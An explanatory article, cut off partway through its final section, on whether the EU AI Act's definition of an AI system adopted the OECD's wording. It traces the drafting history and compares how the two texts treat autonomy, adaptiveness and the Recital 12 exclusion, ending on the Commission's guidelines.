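# Did the EU AI Act adopt the OECD definition of AI?

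## What do the two definitions say, and what does the claim assert?

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Most of its rules apply to "AI systems", which Article 3(1) defines. Lawyers, journalists and officials often say that the EU adopted this definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 member countries that sets common policy standards.

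The claim that the EU AI Act adopted the OECD definition of AI is mostly right about the wording, since the two definitions share their core word for word. They differ in how they word and where they place autonomy (a system's independence from people) and adaptiveness (its capacity to change by learning while in use). In practice, the EU's term also covers less software than the OECD's because of how the EU's legislators and the European Commission explain it.

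### A recommendation and a law

The OECD's definition of an AI system is part of its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which also contains the OECD AI Principles. Ministers adopted the Recommendation on 22 May 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The current definition dates from a revision of 8 November 2023. The OECD revised other parts of the Recommendation in May 2024 but did not change the definition.

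OECD recommendations are not legally binding. The OECD describes them as a political commitment and expects Adherents (its members and the other governments that have signed up) to do their best to carry them out. It currently counts 47 Adherents. The definition only fixes what "AI system" means "for the purpose of this Recommendation". The text calls on companies and other organisations that build or run AI to follow the principles, but a company that ignores the call faces no penalty under it, so nobody has to settle whether a borderline program is an AI system in the OECD's sense.

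Most regulators have issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations on AI, but the EU chose binding rules, according to the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*. As an EU regulation, the AI Act applies directly in every member state, without national legislation. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), has applied since 2 February 2025. According to the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the Act applies only to systems that meet this definition. (General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are covered in a separate chapter.) A company whose software falls outside the definition therefore avoids the Act's bans on certain practices, its duties for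 high-risk systems, and the fines for violating either. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The wording of Article 3(1) has not changed since. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a package of amendments to the Act, changes only other parts of Article 3. It rewrites the definition of a "safety component" and adds two definitions of smaller companies. The law firm White & Case reported in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026.

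### The two texts side by side

The Commission splits the EU definition into seven elements, all of which also appear in the OECD definition. The table lists them in the OECD's order, with the EU wording taken from *Article 3* of the EU AI Act.

| Element | OECD wording | EU wording | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-based system | "a machine-based system that" | "a machine-based system that" | Identical |
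| Objectives | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | "for explicit or implicit objectives" | Identical |
| Inference | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Identical |
| Outputs | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | Identical |
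| Environments | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | "that can influence physical or virtual environments" | Identical |
| Autonomy | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Different |
| Adaptiveness | systems vary in their levels of "adaptiveness after deployment" | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Different |

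Article 3(1) has 51 words after "means", and 33 of them reproduce the OECD's first sentence from "a machine-based system" onward, in the same order. The other 18 deal with autonomy and adaptiveness and come mid-sentence, before the objectives. The OECD covers those two features in a separate second sentence of 13 words.

### What the elements mean

A spam filter is a useful example, and one the Commission also uses. Suppose a company collects many e-mails, has people label each one as spam or not spam, and trains a model on the labeled e-mails. The trained filter then sorts new mail as it arrives.

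The filter is machine-based because it runs on a computer. This element excludes very little, because the European Commission also counts quantum computers, and even biological systems that can compute, as machine-based.

Its objective is to label e-mails correctly. An objective is explicit if the developers encode it in the system, for instance as an error score that training has to minimise. It is implicit if people can only deduce it from the training data, the system's rules or its behaviour. *What is AI?*, an OECD post on how to read the revised definition, gives the example of a language model that learns to imitate human writing, where the engineers may not know what objectives the data contain. An objective in this sense differs from the purpose for which a company sells the product, which might be to keep a law firm's inboxes usable. The EU AI Act makes this distinction in *Recital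 12*, a paragraph of the preamble that guides interpretation of the definition but is not a rule.

Inference is the difficult term, because engineers normally use it for the step in which a finished system turns an input into an output, here an e-mail into a label. Both definitions refer to inferring *how to* generate outputs, which the OECD and the EU both take to include the building phase, when training derives the filter's model from the labelled e-mails. Both also accept logic- and knowledge-based approaches, which reason from facts and rules that people have encoded, so a system can qualify without learning from data. In early expert systems for medical diagnosis, for example, specialists supplied the medical knowledge and the program drew conclusions from a patient's symptoms.

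The same filter can produce several kinds of output. An estimate that a message is 97% likely to be spam is a prediction, a banner advising the user to delete the message is a recommendation, and moving it to the junk folder without asking is a decision. The fourth kind, content, means new material such as text, images or video, which a filter does not normally produce. The OECD added "content" in 2023 to make clear that the Recommendation applies to generative AI, although it regards content as technically a subset of the other three.

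Those outputs must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment. The filter changes a mailbox, which is a virtual environment, and a robot arm that picks up a box changes a physical one.

Autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement, so a system does not have to run unattended. The European Commission considers it enough that a system produces an output that no person manually controlled or exactly specified, even if a person typed in the input. The spam filter easily meets this standard, since nobody decides where each message goes.

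Adaptiveness is a system's ability to keep changing after release. A spam filter that keeps learning whenever a user clicks "not spam" is adaptive and may treat the same message differently next month, unlike one that its maker trained once and then froze. The OECD considers this somewhat important for regulators, because the results of a safety test done at release may no longer hold once the system has changed.

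So the trained spam filter is an AI system under both texts. Meeting the Act's definition brings it within reach of the law, but what the law requires of its maker depends mostly on what the filter is for. Norton Rose Fulbright's *The EU's AI Act* (2023), a law firm's summary of the political agreement on the Act, lists spam filters among the minimal-risk applications that carry no obligations, and the European Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act.

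### Where the claim comes from

On 9 December 2023, after three days of talks, negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council of the EU (the institution in which member states' governments sit) reached a provisional agreement on the Act, which the Council announced the same day. According to the Council's *Artificial intelligence act* (2023), the compromise "aligns the definition with the approach proposed by the OECD" to provide clear enough criteria for distinguishing AI from simpler software. Aligning a definition with the OECD's approach is much less than copying the OECD's definition.

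Summaries were less careful. Two days later the Society for Computers and Law (SCL), a British association for technology lawyers, wrote in *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* (2023) that the regulation "aligns the definition of AI with that of the OECD", leaving out the word "approach". Norton Rose Fulbright wrote that the final text would define AI "with reference to the OECD definition", then quoted the OECD's first sentence without the second. *AI Act*, in the European criminal law journal eucrim, kept the Council's phrase about the approach but followed it with a colon and the OECD's first sentence in quotation marks, where a reader would expect the Act's own definition. Anyone relying on that report would conclude that the EU definition doesn't mention autonomy or adaptiveness.

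This is understandable, because the Council did not add the final compromise text to its announcement until 2 February 2024. Commentators who wanted to quote a definition in December 2023 had the OECD's new wording but no final EU wording to compare it with.

The claim predates the December deal. In March 2023, *EU AI Act definition of AI aligns with OECD definition*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, described a text agreed among members of the European Parliament as effectively the OECD's. That June, the data-science blog Oralytics published *EU AI Act adopts OECD Definition of AI* (2023), but the body of the post hedged, saying that the Act "adopts, or is based on" the OECD definition. Both compared a draft of the Act with the OECD's 2019 wording, which had not yet been revised, so whether they were right doesn't settle whether the claim is true of the current texts. When the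 OECD revised its definition that November, *OECD updates definition of Artificial Intelligence*, on the legal site CR-online, reported that the new version was expected to go into the EU's rules.

The OECD (2024) made the strongest official version of the claim in a report for its ministers dated 24 April 2024, where it stated that the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI had "adopted the updated OECD definition". Its overview page on the AI Principles is slightly milder, listing the European Union among the jurisdictions that "use" its definition. More recently, Adams, Bogen and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook on legal definitions of AI from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, that the Act "uses the OECD AI definition" while adding tiers of risk.

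The OECD knows its own definition better than anyone, but it has a stake in whether the Act aligns with it. When it explained the 2023 revision, the OECD named alignment with rule-making in the EU and Japan as a strategic aim, and said that such alignment would reinforce its own position in international AI governance. Its statement about the Act could still be right, but this interest is a reason to check the statement against the texts.

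### What "adopted" could mean

Part of the trouble is that people use "adopted" for at least three different things.

The most literal reading of the claim is that the EU copied the OECD's words. The core of the definition matches exactly, but the wording on autonomy and adaptiveness differs. "Copied" also implies that the OECD's wording came first, which can't be established from the final texts without the drafts and their dates. Some of the wording in the OECD's 2023 revision had already appeared in EU drafts.

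A looser reading is that the EU followed the OECD's approach, which defines AI systems by their capacity to infer outputs from inputs in pursuit of some objective. This reading is closest to what the Council announced in December 2023. It is also the easiest to satisfy, since a text could depart from the OECD's wording in several places and still follow its approach. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act also supports this reading, since the legislators wanted the definition "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" and did not name the OECD.

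The claim has practical consequences if it means that the EU adopted the scope of the OECD definition, so that the same software counts as an AI system under both. A company asking whether the Act applies to its product needs to know whether this is true. Identical wording does not guarantee it, because a preamble, official guidelines or a court can narrow a phrase without changing it. The OECD never asked for identical scope. It explains that its definition does not pre-empt the regulatory choices of individual jurisdictions, and that those who apply it in a specific context may need extra criteria to narrow it. The trained spam filter cannot test this reading because both definitions cover it. A better test would be a filter that learns nothing and deletes every message from addresses that somebody listed by hand.

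## How did the OECD's wording get into the AI Act?

The OECD and the EU each contributed phrases that the two definitions share. The OECD published a definition in 2019, and the EU's institutions wrote their own versions between 2021 and 2023. In November 2023 the OECD revised its text, partly with wording already in EU drafts. A month later the EU's negotiators agreed on a definition that closely follows the revision.

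### The Commission starts with a list

In May 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives" by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence "real or virtual environments". It described AI systems as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but did not mention inference, content or adaptiveness. The United States copied most of the definition into a federal statute in 2020, so it already had some legal standing when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021.

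The Commission borrowed parts of the OECD's definition and changed others. *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* (Trincado Castán, 2024) compares the successive versions and finds three elements in common: human-defined objectives, the OECD's three kinds of output, and influence on an environment. The Commission moved autonomy from the definition to a recital. It also added "content" to the outputs, more than a year and a half before ChatGPT made generative AI widely known.

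The biggest change was to the kind of thing being defined. Where the OECD had "a machine-based system", the Commission had "software" developed with at least one technique from a list in Annex I of the proposal. The list had three parts:

- (a) machine learning
- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation (updating probabilities as evidence comes in), and search and optimisation methods

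Part (c) caused most of the trouble. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical approach to produce a prediction for an objective that a person chose. A satnav uses a search method to recommend a route. Neither needs to learn or reason in any interesting sense, but both seem to meet every element of the Commission's definition. Patrick Glauner, an AI researcher whose 2021 assessment Trincado Castán cites, concluded that the Act would cover virtually any present or future computer program. Technology companies and trade associations, including Intel, IBM and DigitalEurope, also told the Commission that the definition was too broad. They were partly worried about the cost of compliance, which estimates put at about €5,000 to €400,000, although other researchers doubted those figures.

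Some critics wanted an even broader definition. If a public authority wrongly refuses someone a benefit, it makes little difference to that person whether a neural network or a hand-written formula produced the refusal. On this view, the law should regulate uses rather than techniques, and a few legal scholars suggested calling it something like a "Software Act". A closed list also lets developers escape the law by choosing a technique that isn't on it. The Commission had partly anticipated this by giving itself the power to update Annex I, but that meant companies could not be sure the law's scope would stay the same.

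### The Council adds inference

Member states' governments wanted a narrower definition. The Council responded to criticism that the definition was too broad with a compromise text only seven months after the proposal, according to *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (Malgieri and Tiani, 2021). Slovenia, which then chaired the Council's meetings, drafted the text after 18 member states had sent written comments.

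That text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dates from 29 November 2021 and defines an AI system by three steps. The system receives "machine and/or human-based data and inputs", "infers how to achieve" the objectives that people have set for it, using learning, reasoning or modelling, and generates outputs. The Council explained that it wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems" that people do not normally regard as AI. Article 3(1) of this text included inference almost two years before the OECD added it to its own definition. It also did so a year before the Council's position of December 2022, to which Trincado Castán credits inference.

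The Council's draft, however, requires a system to infer how to *achieve objectives*, while the OECD's revision requires it to infer how to *generate outputs*. The Council's wording is arguably more demanding, since a program can produce an output without working out how to reach a goal.

On 6 December 2022, the Council adopted its negotiating position, known as a general approach, which deleted Annex I. The position limited the definition to systems developed through machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches (Pingen, 2023, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*). It also dropped "human-defined" from the objectives and required a system to operate with "elements of autonomy".

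The Council deleted part (c) but moved several of its techniques into new recitals, where Bayesian estimation and search and optimisation reappeared as examples of the two remaining approaches. Trincado Castán reads the change as excluding software that uses such methods without building a machine-learning or knowledge-based system, so the spreadsheet would probably have been excluded. Under another recital, a system that used only rules defined by people to carry out operations automatically should not count as AI. That exclusion is not in the OECD's definition, but it remains in Recital 12 of the final Act.

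### Parliament turns to the OECD

Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) went back to the OECD's text. In March 2023 their negotiators agreed to define AI as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that can, "for explicit or implicit objectives", generate outputs "influencing physical or virtual environments". The news site Euractiv obtained the definition, and Biometric Update reprinted it. The term "machine-based" was still there when Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, although Euractiv's sources had expected it to be removed.

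Most of this comes from the OECD's 2019 definition, including the phrase about autonomy. The MEPs left out the Council's reference to inference and any list of techniques. They also removed "content", which was not in the 2019 text, from the outputs and explained in a recital that content counts as a kind of prediction. But they departed from the OECD's wording in two places. Objectives could be "explicit or implicit", where the OECD had required them to be human-defined, and "real" environments became "physical" ones. The first change was controversial. The philosopher Luciano Floridi thought it was a mistake because it seemed to allow for machines with objectives of their own.

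Parliament wanted the OECD's definition even though its own legal affairs committee had drafted a much narrower one, which left out logic-based systems. Parliament's recital gave the official reasons, saying that alignment with international organisations would "ensure legal certainty, harmonisation and wide acceptance". Legal certainty matters most to companies that sell the same product in several countries, because they would otherwise have to check it against a different definition of AI in each. The OECD similarly argues that a shared definition lets different countries' rules work together.

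According to Agence Europe's *AI Act MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote*, several political groups in Parliament and some industry bodies had also asked for alignment with the OECD definition. MEPs disagreed about how much software the law should cover, and left-of-centre members wanted it to cover more. A definition that governments had already accepted elsewhere was probably easier to agree on than one written by either camp, although nobody involved seems to have said so publicly.

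The OECD's 2019 wording did not solve the original problem. Trincado Castán points out that "machine-based system" could still cover conventional software that had been on the market for decades. Parliament wrote in a recital that the definition would be based on "learning, reasoning or modelling capabilities", but included none of the three in the definition itself. Autonomy was the only element that might have excluded ordinary programs, and it is hard to say how much autonomy is enough.

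### The OECD revises its text during the negotiations

The trilogues, the closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, began on 14 June 2023. The Council's definition referred to inference and named two families of techniques. Parliament's was a version of the OECD definition, which the OECD was then rewriting.

The OECD adopted its revised definition on 8 November 2023, on a proposal from its Committee on Digital Economy Policy. The revision reworded the parts on objectives and environments, added references to inference, content and adaptiveness, and dropped the 2019 phrase "designed to operate".

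| Version | What it defines | Objectives | Inference | Content | Environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, May 2019 | Machine-based system | Human-defined | No | No | Real or virtual |
| Commission, April 2021 | Software using listed techniques | Human-defined | No | Yes | Those it interacts with |
| Council, November 2021 | System using listed techniques | Human-defined | Yes | Yes | Those it interacts with |
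| Council, December 2022 | System using either of two approaches | A given set | Yes | Yes | Those it interacts with |
| Parliament, June 2023 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | No | In a recital only | Physical or virtual |
| OECD, November 2023 | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Physical or virtual |
| AI Act, final text | Machine-based system | Explicit or implicit | Yes | Yes | Physical or virtual |

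The OECD revised its definition early partly to align with the EU and Japan. Euractiv reported in a headline on 9 November that the OECD had updated the definition "to inform EU's AI Act". The compliance software company iubenda wrote that the EU had received the revised definition in mid-October, before the OECD formally adopted it. A vendor's blog is weak evidence of what the OECD shared with the EU, but the date fits with what the Council was doing at the time.

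The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note to member states' ambassadors dated 24 November 2023, listed the articles that negotiators had provisionally agreed in July and early October. Article 3, which contains the definition, was not among them. The note also listed twelve topics that still needed a political decision in December, and the definition was not one of those either. So officials had probably settled it, or come close, at technical meetings in the weeks around the OECD's revision.

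The revised wording suited both the Council of the EU and Parliament. It included the Council's reference to inference and Parliament's references to objectives and environments, but not the list of techniques that Parliament had opposed. The Council credited the OECD's approach when it announced the deal in December. The final text follows the OECD's new first sentence but keeps "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" from Parliament's version. As a result, some of the words in Article 3(1) that differ from the current OECD definition match the 2019 one.

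### Who borrowed from whom?

In the last step, the wording fairly clearly moved from the OECD to the Act. Adaptiveness does not appear in the Commission's proposal, the Council's general approach or Parliament's position. It appears in the OECD's November 2023 revision and then in the Act, and Trincado Castán found nothing in the available trilogue texts to explain how to interpret it. The exact clause about inferring how to generate outputs from inputs is also missing from the three earlier EU texts and appears in the OECD's revision before the Act. EU negotiators are very unlikely to have come up with both independently.

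Trincado Castán argues that the OECD's revision reflected several years of debate about the definition, much of it in Brussels. The Commission's original version already included "content", the Council's included inference, and Parliament's included "explicit or implicit" and "physical". On this account, the EU adopted an OECD text that drew partly on EU wording. The publication dates support this view but don't prove it, because a phrase first published in an EU draft may have come from an OECD meeting. Most EU member states also belong to the OECD, so ideas could have passed in either direction before publication.

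The case for an EU origin is weakest for inference. In 2019 the OECD's expert group described AI systems as using "machine- and human-based inputs" and "model inference to formulate options for information or action". The OECD left this description out of its definition, but the US Congress put it into the 2020 statute. The Council's draft of November 2021 closely resembles the expert group's description, with "machine and/or human-based data and inputs" and "infers". The Council said it wanted the change to keep traditional software out, but did not say where the wording came from. Given the resemblance, the OECD may have taken back in 2023 an idea that its own experts had supplied in 2019.

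The phrase "explicit or implicit" could also have come from the OECD. Its experts began their sessions on the revision in November 2022, four months before the MEPs reached their agreement, so the MEPs may have seen or heard about OECD drafts. Parliament's recital referred to the "work of international organisations", which would cover unfinished work as well as the 2019 text. The Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, a research group at Berkeley, had already distinguished explicit from implicit objectives in a position paper it sent to the Commission in 2021. The paper's example was a self-driving car whose explicit objective is to get from A to B and whose implicit objectives include not killing pedestrians. Both the MEPs and the OECD's experts could have taken the idea from that paper or from the wider research literature.

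The word "content" is hard to trace for a different reason. The Commission published it first, but the OECD could have added it independently, because anyone updating a definition of AI in 2023 would have wanted it to cover systems that generate text and images.

The best evidence of influence on the OECD is its replacement of "real" with "physical", which it said was partly meant to align with other international processes. The AI Act is an obvious candidate, since Parliament's position had "physical or virtual environments" and a recital in the Council's 2021 draft already referred to a "physical or digital dimension". But the change makes hardly any difference, because nobody seems to have thought that a virtual environment was unreal for legal purposes.

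Over a longer period, the OECD has mostly influenced other definitions of AI. For *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), Sun, Parker and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents to trace the origins of AI definitions. They found that most definitions in regulations and technical standards derive from the OECD's frameworks. They traced the majority to a few sources, chiefly the OECD experts' 2019 paper and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. The textbook treats AI as the study of agents that perceive an environment and act on it, and every version in the table similarly refers to inputs, outputs and environments.

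These shared origins support the popular claim in a loose sense, because even the Commission's 2021 proposal started from ideas already in an OECD definition. They also make specific borrowings harder to establish, since two groups of drafters working from the same few sources can arrive at similar phrases without copying each other. Sun and colleagues add that reusing the original texts spread their ambiguities along with their wording.

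## Where do the two texts still differ, and does it matter?

The two definitions differ only on autonomy and adaptiveness. The OECD covers both in the second sentence of its definition, which describes how AI systems vary and sets no test for any individual system. The EU put both in the sentence that defines an AI system, so a company has to check its own product against them.

The placement can change what a definition covers. For example, a vehicle with only one speed could be a car under a definition that ends "Different cars vary in their speed", but not under a literal reading of one that begins "a vehicle designed to travel at varying speeds".

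### Autonomy

The EU kept the 2019 phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" after the OECD dropped it. The OECD explained that people might take the old wording to describe "a single system whose level of autonomy and adaptiveness might change over time". On that reading, the definition would cover a car that can switch between manual driving and steering itself, but might not cover a chatbot that always works the same way.

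Article 3(1) is easier to misread this way than the 2019 text was. The OECD's old sentence used the plural "AI systems", so readers could easily take the levels to vary from one system to the next. The EU attached the same words to the singular "a machine-based system". The responsible OECD committee approved the new wording on 16 October 2023, nearly eight weeks before the deal on the Act, so the EU's negotiators had time to reconsider. It isn't clear why they kept the old phrase, but it may be because Parliament and the Council had both made autonomy a requirement in their drafts, and the OECD's new second sentence would have reduced it to a remark.

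The misreading does not seem to have caused any trouble. Recital 12 of the EU AI Act uses the plural again and requires only "some degree of independence". The European Commission treats this as a minimum that a system can meet with a fixed level of autonomy. It also calls autonomy "a necessary condition", so a system with none falls outside the Act. The Commission describes the required independence as "some reasonable degree", but "reasonable" is not in the recital, and the Commission doesn't say how much is reasonable.

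Suppose a surgeon moves a handle and a robotic arm copies each movement exactly. The Commission excludes systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention", so the arm is not an AI system under the Act. The OECD definition doesn't require autonomy, but the arm probably falls outside it too, because it only copies the surgeon's movements and doesn't infer how to generate outputs.

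When a doctor types a patient's symptoms into an expert system and it recommends a diagnosis, the European Commission still finds some independence, because the doctor has delegated a task and the program produces the recommendation on its own. The OECD reaches the same result more directly, since it accepts input from people as well as machines.

The Commission's autonomy test excludes very little on its own. If someone types 1,234 × 5,678 into a pocket calculator, nobody has specified the answer, 7,006,652, in advance. Whoever programmed the multiplication arguably specified it indirectly, but much the same is true of the expert system, whose conclusions follow from rules that specialists wrote. It would be strange to call a calculator an AI system, but if it isn't one, the reason must be that it doesn't infer in the relevant sense.

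The autonomy requirement is hard to separate from inference. The European Commission writes that the two "go hand in hand" and that the capacity to infer brings about autonomy. If that's right, any system that meets the first sentence of the OECD definition already has some autonomy, and the EU's extra requirement excludes nothing that the OECD includes. A counterexample would be a system that works out its own outputs while a person controls every one of them, which is close to a contradiction.

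The word "designed" may matter slightly more. It refers to how the maker built the system, so software probably does not fall outside the Act just because a customer has an employee approve every recommendation. The degree of autonomy matters mainly later, when the provider plans human oversight and other safeguards.

### Adaptiveness

Under Article 3(1), an AI system "may exhibit" adaptiveness. The European Commission concludes that the feature is optional, so a spam filter that its maker trained once and then froze is still an AI system. The OECD definition has the same effect. The OECD added adaptiveness because "some AI systems" keep evolving after release, such as recommender systems that adjust to a user's tastes and voice recognition that adjusts to a user's voice.

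Deleting "and that may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" from the EU's definition would not change which systems meet it, but the phrase does help counter two bad arguments. A company might argue that real AI learns as it goes, so its frozen model is ordinary software. The word "may" rules that out. A company might also argue that a product that has changed itself since its release is no longer the system the law covers. The mention of adaptiveness makes that argument harder to maintain.

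The phrase can also mislead, because a reader who sees adaptiveness listed as one of seven "main elements" could easily mistake it for a requirement. Even the European Commission is not entirely consistent. It says that some software with a narrow capacity to infer may fall outside the definition because of its "limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust autonomously their output". This could just mean that the software responds crudely to different inputs. But if it means that the software doesn't learn after release, the Commission is treating the lack of an optional feature as a reason to exclude software, which is hard to reconcile with the word "may" in the definition.

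### The exclusion in Recital 12

Recital 12 has a larger effect on scope than the wording on autonomy and adaptiveness. Right after asking for close alignment with international organisations, the legislators of the EU AI Act wrote that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". ("Natural persons" is the legal term for human beings, as opposed to companies.)

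The OECD's definition has no such exclusion, and the OECD seems to accept rules written by people. It counts rules as an input that humans may provide, and says that an AI system's implicit objectives can come from "a set of rules specified by a human". Elsewhere it gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Engineers gave Deep Blue the rules of chess, but those rules only let it play legal moves. Its good moves came largely from reasoning about how the game might continue.

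The EU's exclusion can't extend to every program whose rules come from people. Recital 12 also lists logic- and knowledge-based approaches among the techniques that make inference possible, and people write all the rules in a typical expert system. The two passages are compatible only if the exclusion covers programs that just carry out their rules, and not programs that use rules to derive conclusions nobody wrote down. The spam filter that deletes every message from a hand-written list of addresses clearly just carries out its rules.

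Other cases are much harder. Say a welfare office has 300 rules for deciding who can get a benefit. One contractor writes them as if-then statements in ordinary code. Another loads the same rules into an inference engine, a general-purpose program that combines facts and rules to reach conclusions. Both programs give every applicant the same answer. Under the recital's wording, the first looks like excluded software and the second like a knowledge-based AI system, so the office's legal duties could depend on how the contractor organised the code.

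How much this matters depends on the legal weight of a recital. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, from an information site, states the usual view that recitals "do not bind on their own", although authorities and courts read the articles in their light. EU courts can use a recital to clarify an ambiguous article but not to contradict a clear one. The word "infers" in Article 3(1) is ambiguous enough to leave a lot of room for clarification. A court would probably ask whether a program that only follows hand-written rules "infers" how to generate its outputs, and Recital 12 is a strong reason to answer no. If the legislators had put the exclusion in Article 3(1), it could have applied even to programs that clearly infer.

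The same recital sets another limit that the OECD definition lacks, saying that the capacity to infer goes beyond "basic data processing by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling". A regulator could therefore accept that a program infers but conclude that its inference is too basic for it to count as an AI system. The Commission relies on this limit for some of the exclusions in its guidelines. Those guidelines are not binding either, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

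### Two more literal copies

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, followed the OECD more closely than the EU did. Article 2 of its Framework Convention on AI, a treaty opened for signature on 5 September 2024, reproduces both sentences of the OECD's 2023 definition (Council of Europe, 2024). Apart from punctuation and spelling out "artificial intelligence", the only change is that outputs "may" influence environments instead of "can", which hardly matters. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) names the OECD revision of 8 November 2023 as the source, and gives the quality of the OECD's work and the need for common terminology as reasons for using it.

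So a binding text could keep the OECD's second sentence. The EU may have had more reason to rewrite it, because a sentence that only describes how AI systems differ creates no obligation, and the Act applies directly to companies. The convention binds governments, which have some choice in how they carry it out.

The Council of Europe's convention also complicates the argument about Recital 12. The convention copies the OECD's wording, and the Council explains that this definition contrasts AI systems with "simpler traditional software systems based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". This is nearly the same as the EU's exclusion, even though the convention's definition doesn't contain the EU's changes. The exclusion may therefore just spell out what the OECD's "infers" already implies, in which case Recital 12 doesn't narrow the definition.

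This is weak evidence of what the OECD meant. The European Commission represented the EU in the negotiations, and the drafters list the AI Act among the texts they took into account, so they probably borrowed the phrase from the EU. They also took note of the explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) had published in March, but they don't say how it fits with the contrast they drew. And the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention.

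According to the Council of Europe, governments that join the convention may specify the definition further in their own law "without limiting its scope". This could be a problem for the EU, which the academic article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists among the early signatories. If the shared wording does cover some software that runs on hand-written rules, the EU can't rely on the AI Act alone to meet its obligations for that software. The problem is probably small, because the convention also lets governments use laws that apply to any technology, such as those on discrimination or data protection.

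The United States copied most of the OECD's 2019 wording into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, but omitted the sentence on autonomy. The OECD's 2023 revision then left the US definition out of date. The same could happen to Article 3(1), which will not change automatically if the OECD revises its text again.

### The wording in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, neither definition has changed since the EU published the Act in July 2024. The OECD lists no revision of its Recommendation after May 2024.

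The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), did not amend the AI Act's Article 3(1) or Recital 12.

The Omnibus did change which rules apply to AI systems, and when. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned certain AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The main duties for high-risk systems will now apply only from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. A company with borderline software in a high-risk field therefore has more time before its classification matters much.

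The European Union added an Annex XIV to the Act, which lists types of AI system so that the independent bodies that check some high-risk products can state which types they are competent to assess. One entry covers "symbolic AI, expert and knowledge-based systems", along with AI systems based on search and optimisation. Unlike a recital, an annex is part of the binding text, so Annex XIV makes it harder to argue that only systems that learn from data are AI systems. But the entry covers only software that already meets the definition in Article 3(1), so it does not establish that every route planner or program built on hand-written rules is an AI system.

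## How does the Commission read the definition, and what software does it leave out?

The EU AI Act requires the Commission to publish guidelines on how to apply the definition in Article 3(1). The Commission approved a draft on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. It formally adopted the guidelines on 29 July 2025, with the same 64 paragraphs and no change of substance.

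The Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically in its guidelines, which are not binding. It plans to update its interpretation as new questions and uses arise, according to *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), the web page that announced the draft. Still, a company with a borderline product has little other guidance, so the guidelines probably matter more than their legal status suggests.

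### Where the Commission follows the OECD

Like the OECD, the European Commission reads "infers how to" as covering both the building and the use of a system. It cites the OECD's explanatory memorandum for dividing a system's life into these two phases, and adds that a system need not show all seven elements of the definition in both phases.

If part of the inference happens while people build a system, how they build it matters. The European Commission therefore looks for "AI techniques", meaning the two families that Recital 12 names: machine learning, and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Its examples of machine learning include a robot arm that learns to grasp objects by trial and error, and software that groups chemical compounds to find possible new drugs. The legislators had dropped Annex I of the 2021 proposal, which listed techniques, and the Commission has in effect brought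 back a shorter list as guidance.

Neither body's account of inference would exclude much software by itself. The European Commission says that its account doesn't contradict the international technical standard ISO/IEC 22989, which defines inference as "reasoning by which conclusions are derived from known premises". A premise in that sense can be a rule, a model or raw data. So to exclude ordinary software, the Commission also relies on Recital 12's exclusion of rules written solely by people and its remark that inference goes beyond "basic data processing".

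### What the Commission excludes

The European Commission describes four groups of software that fall, or may fall, outside the definition. The easiest exclusion to accept is basic data processing, which follows fixed instructions with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. Examples include an ordinary spreadsheet, a program that averages survey answers, a database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month, and a sales dashboard that displays totals and trends but doesn't recommend which products to promote. The spam filter that deletes every message from a hand-written list of addresses also belongs in this group. It would probably fail the OECD's test as well, because comparing an address with a list is hardly inferring how to do anything.

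The European Commission excludes simple prediction systems from the definition because of how well they perform, even though it accepts that they may technically rely on machine learning. The exclusion covers all systems whose performance "can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule". The Commission's examples are forecasting a share price from its historical average and estimating how long a customer will wait for support from the average of past cases.

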